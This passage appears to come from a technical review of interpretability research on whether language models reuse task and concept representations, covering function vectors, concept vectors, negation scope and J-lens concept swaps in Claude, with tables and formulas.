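Function vectors still work when the prompt's format changes, which is the easiest of the three cases. Todd and colleagues extracted them from prompts in a simple question-and-answer layout, then added them to GPT-J prompts in 20 other layouts. On six tasks, adding the vectors to prompts without examples raised average accuracy from 6.2 to 40.0 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent in the original layout. Results varied a lot between layouts.

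A harder test is whether a vector taken from text works on images. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tried this in models that accept both. They took an in-context task vector from five written examples and inserted it while the model processed a picture. In one task, the examples paired foods with their colours and the picture showed another food. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks. Always giving the most common answer would score 0.14.

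| Information about the task | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Written examples in the prompt | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Vector from written examples | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Image examples in the prompt | not possible | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Vector from image examples | not possible | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The vector from text worked better on pictures than written examples in the prompt. This was partly because the models handled those examples poorly, often just describing the picture. The vector from text also beat the one from images, perhaps because a model has to recognise the example pictures before it can infer the task.

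Two of these models, LLaVA and Idefics2, were ordinary language models before their developers trained them to accept images. Luo and colleagues inserted vectors from the original language models into the image-reading versions. Accuracy was 0.37 in LLaVA and 0.52 in Idefics2, slightly higher than with the models' own vectors. The original models had never processed an image, so their vectors can't contain anything specific to pictures. This is good evidence that the later models reused a task representation formed in text. However, these are small models from 2023 and 2024, and every answer was still a short piece of English text.

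### Adding and subtracting functions

If relations are separate components, it should be possible to recombine them. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One function vector made GPT-J copy the first item (Italy), another made it give the first item's capital (Rome), and a third made it copy the last item (France). They combined the three to get a vector for the capital of the last item (Paris):

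$$v^*_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

If every vector were the sum of a position part and an operation part, "first" and "copy" would cancel and leave "last" and "capital". The table shows the accuracy of eight such combinations, each applied to the last item of a list.

| Operation on the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector extracted from such examples | Combined vector |
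|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise the first letter and return it | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Capitalise the word | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Product to company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Present to past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Singular to plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

For capitals, the combined vector worked almost twice as well as ten examples in the prompt, but it hardly worked for antonyms or French. Its failures on the past tense and plurals are more informative, because GPT-J could do both tasks about 90 per cent of the time when it had examples. The model had the ability, but the combined vector didn't trigger it reliably. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when one mechanism selects a word and another transforms it.

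The table doesn't include a single-vector control like the one for analogies between weight vectors, and even the successes need one. The ordinary country-to-capital vector might often produce the last country's capital without any arithmetic, because that country is closest to the point where the model answers.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (February 2026), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson directly tested whether function vectors are independent of format. They used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tense and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats, which were open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in a second language (normally French), and multiple-choice questions in English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, through Llama 3.1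 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

They chose one set of attention heads by causal effect, as Todd and colleagues had done, and summed their outputs into a function vector. They chose a second set by how consistently the heads represent a relation. For every pair of prompts $i$ and $j$, they computed the cosine similarity of a head's outputs $a_i$ and $a_j$, then scored the head by the rank correlation

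$$\rho\big(\cos(a_i, a_j),\; s_{ij}\big),$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the two prompts share a relation and 0 if they don't. A head scores high if its outputs for two antonym prompts are more alike than its outputs for an antonym prompt and a plural prompt, whatever the formats. The summed output of the best heads is a concept vector.

The top 20 heads picked by the two methods were almost entirely different, with only 0 to 4 in common in each of the four models. The lists overlapped more further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, they shared 28 of their top 100 heads, compared with about ten expected if both lists were chosen at random from the model's 1,024 heads.

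Steering showed that the vectors differ in what they contain. Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts with three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, followed by two English-to-French translations. Models usually translated the query word into French. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of "salé" a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" 2 per cent. The researchers then added antonym vectors from each of the three formats. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

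| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for sweet and mild, so the function vector from French prompts transferred the language as well as the relation. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model open a bracket, as it would before a letter such as "(a)". The concept vector favoured "sweet" every time.

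Across relations and models, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. Opiełka and colleagues measured consistency as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions after steering with vectors from two formats. That measure favours weak vectors, since two vectors with no effect would produce identical predictions. The "salty" example is better evidence, because the concept vectors in it had large effects that were still consistent across formats.

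Another test mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. Concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" for "vivo". The vector seems to have strengthened the antonym relation while the prompt determined the language, as the criterion for reuse requires.

However, concept vectors have almost no effect when the prompt contains no examples of the relation. They can shift the model between tasks already in the prompt, but they can't start a task on their own. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads behind concept vectors may detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which carry it out, or may be a backup that normally contributes little.

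### Does a right angle mean a separate representation?

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" rather than "antonym". But they also found that function vectors within one type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though most pairs of prompts involved different relations, which weakens this conclusion.

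Suppose every function vector has a length of 1 and is the sum of a format part and a relation part at right angles to each other. A similarity of 0.90 between different relations in the same format means that the format part accounts for 90 per cent of the squared length, and the relation part for 10 per cent. If the format parts for open-ended and multiple-choice prompts are at right angles too, then two vectors for the same relation in different formats have a cosine similarity of

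$$\frac{r\cdot r}{1\cdot 1} = 0.1,$$

where $r$ is the relation part. That is an angle of about 84 degrees, even though the relation part is exactly the same in both. Near-orthogonality is therefore what we should expect whether or not the model reuses a representation of "antonym". Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would separate the two possibilities.

The same calculation could explain the bracket. If the format part is three times as long as the relation part, adding the whole vector mostly adds the format.

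The patching results also suggest that part of the representation is shared across formats and languages. Opiełka and colleagues repeated the search for causal heads, but moved each head's average output from one format to another. In Llama 3.1 70B, moving the output of the best single head from multiple-choice to open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the correct answer by 23 percentage points on average. An average over many prompts can't contain the answer to a particular question, so it must contain usable information about the relation. Moving the best heads' outputs between the two languages raised the probability by 22 and 41 points.

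In the other direction, from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts, the best head added only 1 or 2 points. Multiple-choice questions require the model to compare the options and choose a letter, so the relation alone may not be enough to restore the answer. But the answer format doesn't fully explain the difference, because function vectors from multiple-choice prompts still formed a separate group when the expected answer was a word instead of a letter.

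### Finding a negation and its scope

Single-word relations are a fairly easy test of systematicity. Yanaka and Yamamoto used whole sentences from product and service reviews, such as "I do not call customer service often". One task was to find the negating word, here "not". The other was to find its scope, the part of the sentence it negates, here "call customer service often". The test sentences combined words in ways that didn't occur in the examples.

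With ten examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B extracted the scope in 76.0 per cent of sentences and put brackets around it in 69.8 per cent, but named its last word in only 32.6 per cent. It never managed to mark each token as inside or outside the scope. These large differences suggest that the model lacks a representation of scope that it can use equally well for any output format.

Yanaka and Yamamoto then extracted function vectors and in-context task vectors for each task and applied them to prompts without examples. They counted only sentences the model had got right when given examples. For finding the negating word, the vectors recovered about 90 per cent of the correct answers in GPT-J and 80 per cent in Qwen3-4B. For scope, they recovered between 0 and 50 per cent, depending on the model, format and kind of vector.

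The success with negating words is weak evidence that the models understand negation, because a vector that means "copy the negating word" would be enough for this task. The only negating words in the sentences were "not", "no" and "n't", and a simple baseline scored 64.7 per cent, slightly better than either model with ten examples.

The vectors for scope may have failed for several reasons. Most of the answers are several tokens long, which is hard to control with one vector, but the vectors also did poorly when the answer was just the last word. Scope also depends on the structure of each sentence, so one fixed vector can at most prompt the model to identify it. Both models are small, and larger ones may form better vectors. Yanaka and Yamamoto built a separate vector for each format, so they didn't test whether a scope vector transfers between formats. That test would require a vector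 that works in its own format.

### One representation, several questions

A function vector represents an operation, such as finding a country's capital. The input to an operation may also have a reusable vector. If a model has a single representation of "France", the same vector should work when the model looks up the country's capital, language or continent.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory from neuroscience in which the brain makes a few selected contents available to many specialised processes at once. The paper makes no claim about subjective experience. It uses the J-lens to find a vector for each token in a model's vocabulary. For layer $\ell$, the researchers average, over 1,000 prompts, how a small change to the residual stream affects the last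 layer at the same and later positions:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{t,\;t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying the transpose of this matrix by the output vector of "France" gives the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say "France" now or later. To exchange one concept for another, the researchers measure how much of each concept's vector an activation contains and swap the two amounts. If the vectors for "France" and "China" are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, the activation $(4,1,7)$ becomes $(1,4,7)$. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors, here the 7, stays the same.

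In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap to prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model answered each as if it were about China. They then tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The answer that fitted the new concept became the most likely in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

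Swaps succeeded only 40 to 53 per cent of the time. They mostly failed where the original concept's vector had been weakly active, as with number words. The model may handle small numbers without this kind of representation, or it may use directions that the lens doesn't find.

The vector for "China" might also work because it already contains part of the vectors for "Beijing" and "Asia". Gurnee and colleagues tested this with questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs of "the animal that spins webs". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. If the concept's vector worked only because it contained the answer, swapping the concept and swapping the answer should take effect at the same depth. Swaps of the concept took effect in earlier layers, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth.

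In one example, the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from "big" to "long". This suggests that the model used a representation associated with English before producing a Chinese word, although a single example can't show how common this is.

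In the most informative experiment, changing one vector affected some tasks but not others. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced its vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it processed the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It also gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" and the franc as the currency before the euro. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish text. The results were similar across eight passages.

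The model therefore represents the passage's language in at least two ways. It uses one to answer several kinds of question and another to write the next words. A vector that many tasks use can have no effect on another task that needs the same information.

All the swaps in these experiments were on Claude, whose weights are not public. Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model, so outside researchers can at least apply the method to other models.

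### Vectors, heads or neither

Reuse is easiest to find among attention heads. Todd and colleagues used one small set of heads for every task. In the work on format, one head in layer 31 of Llama 3.1 70B was among the five with the largest effects, both when patching within a format and when patching between formats. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that pass on the directions of the J-lens especially faithfully. When they switched off the top 1 per cent of these heads, the model reported an injected concept in 9 per cent of trials, down from 54 per cent, while its most likely next token in ordinary text changed at only 5 per cent of positions. Switching off random heads in the same layers didn't reduce the reports.

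But a head shared across formats doesn't necessarily carry the same vector in each. It could carry one vector for antonyms in open-ended prompts and an unrelated one for antonyms in multiple-choice questions.

Whether a vector works in a new setting depends on what changes. Task vectors still work with new layouts, and even after a switch from text to pictures, as long as the kind of answer stays the same. When the language or format of the answer changes, function vectors carry over the old one. Concept vectors come closer to representing only the relation, but they are independent of format partly because of how the researchers chose the heads, and they can't start a task by themselves. The swaps in Claude show that several operations can use the same country vector, but not that the model uses one "capital of" operation for every wording and language.
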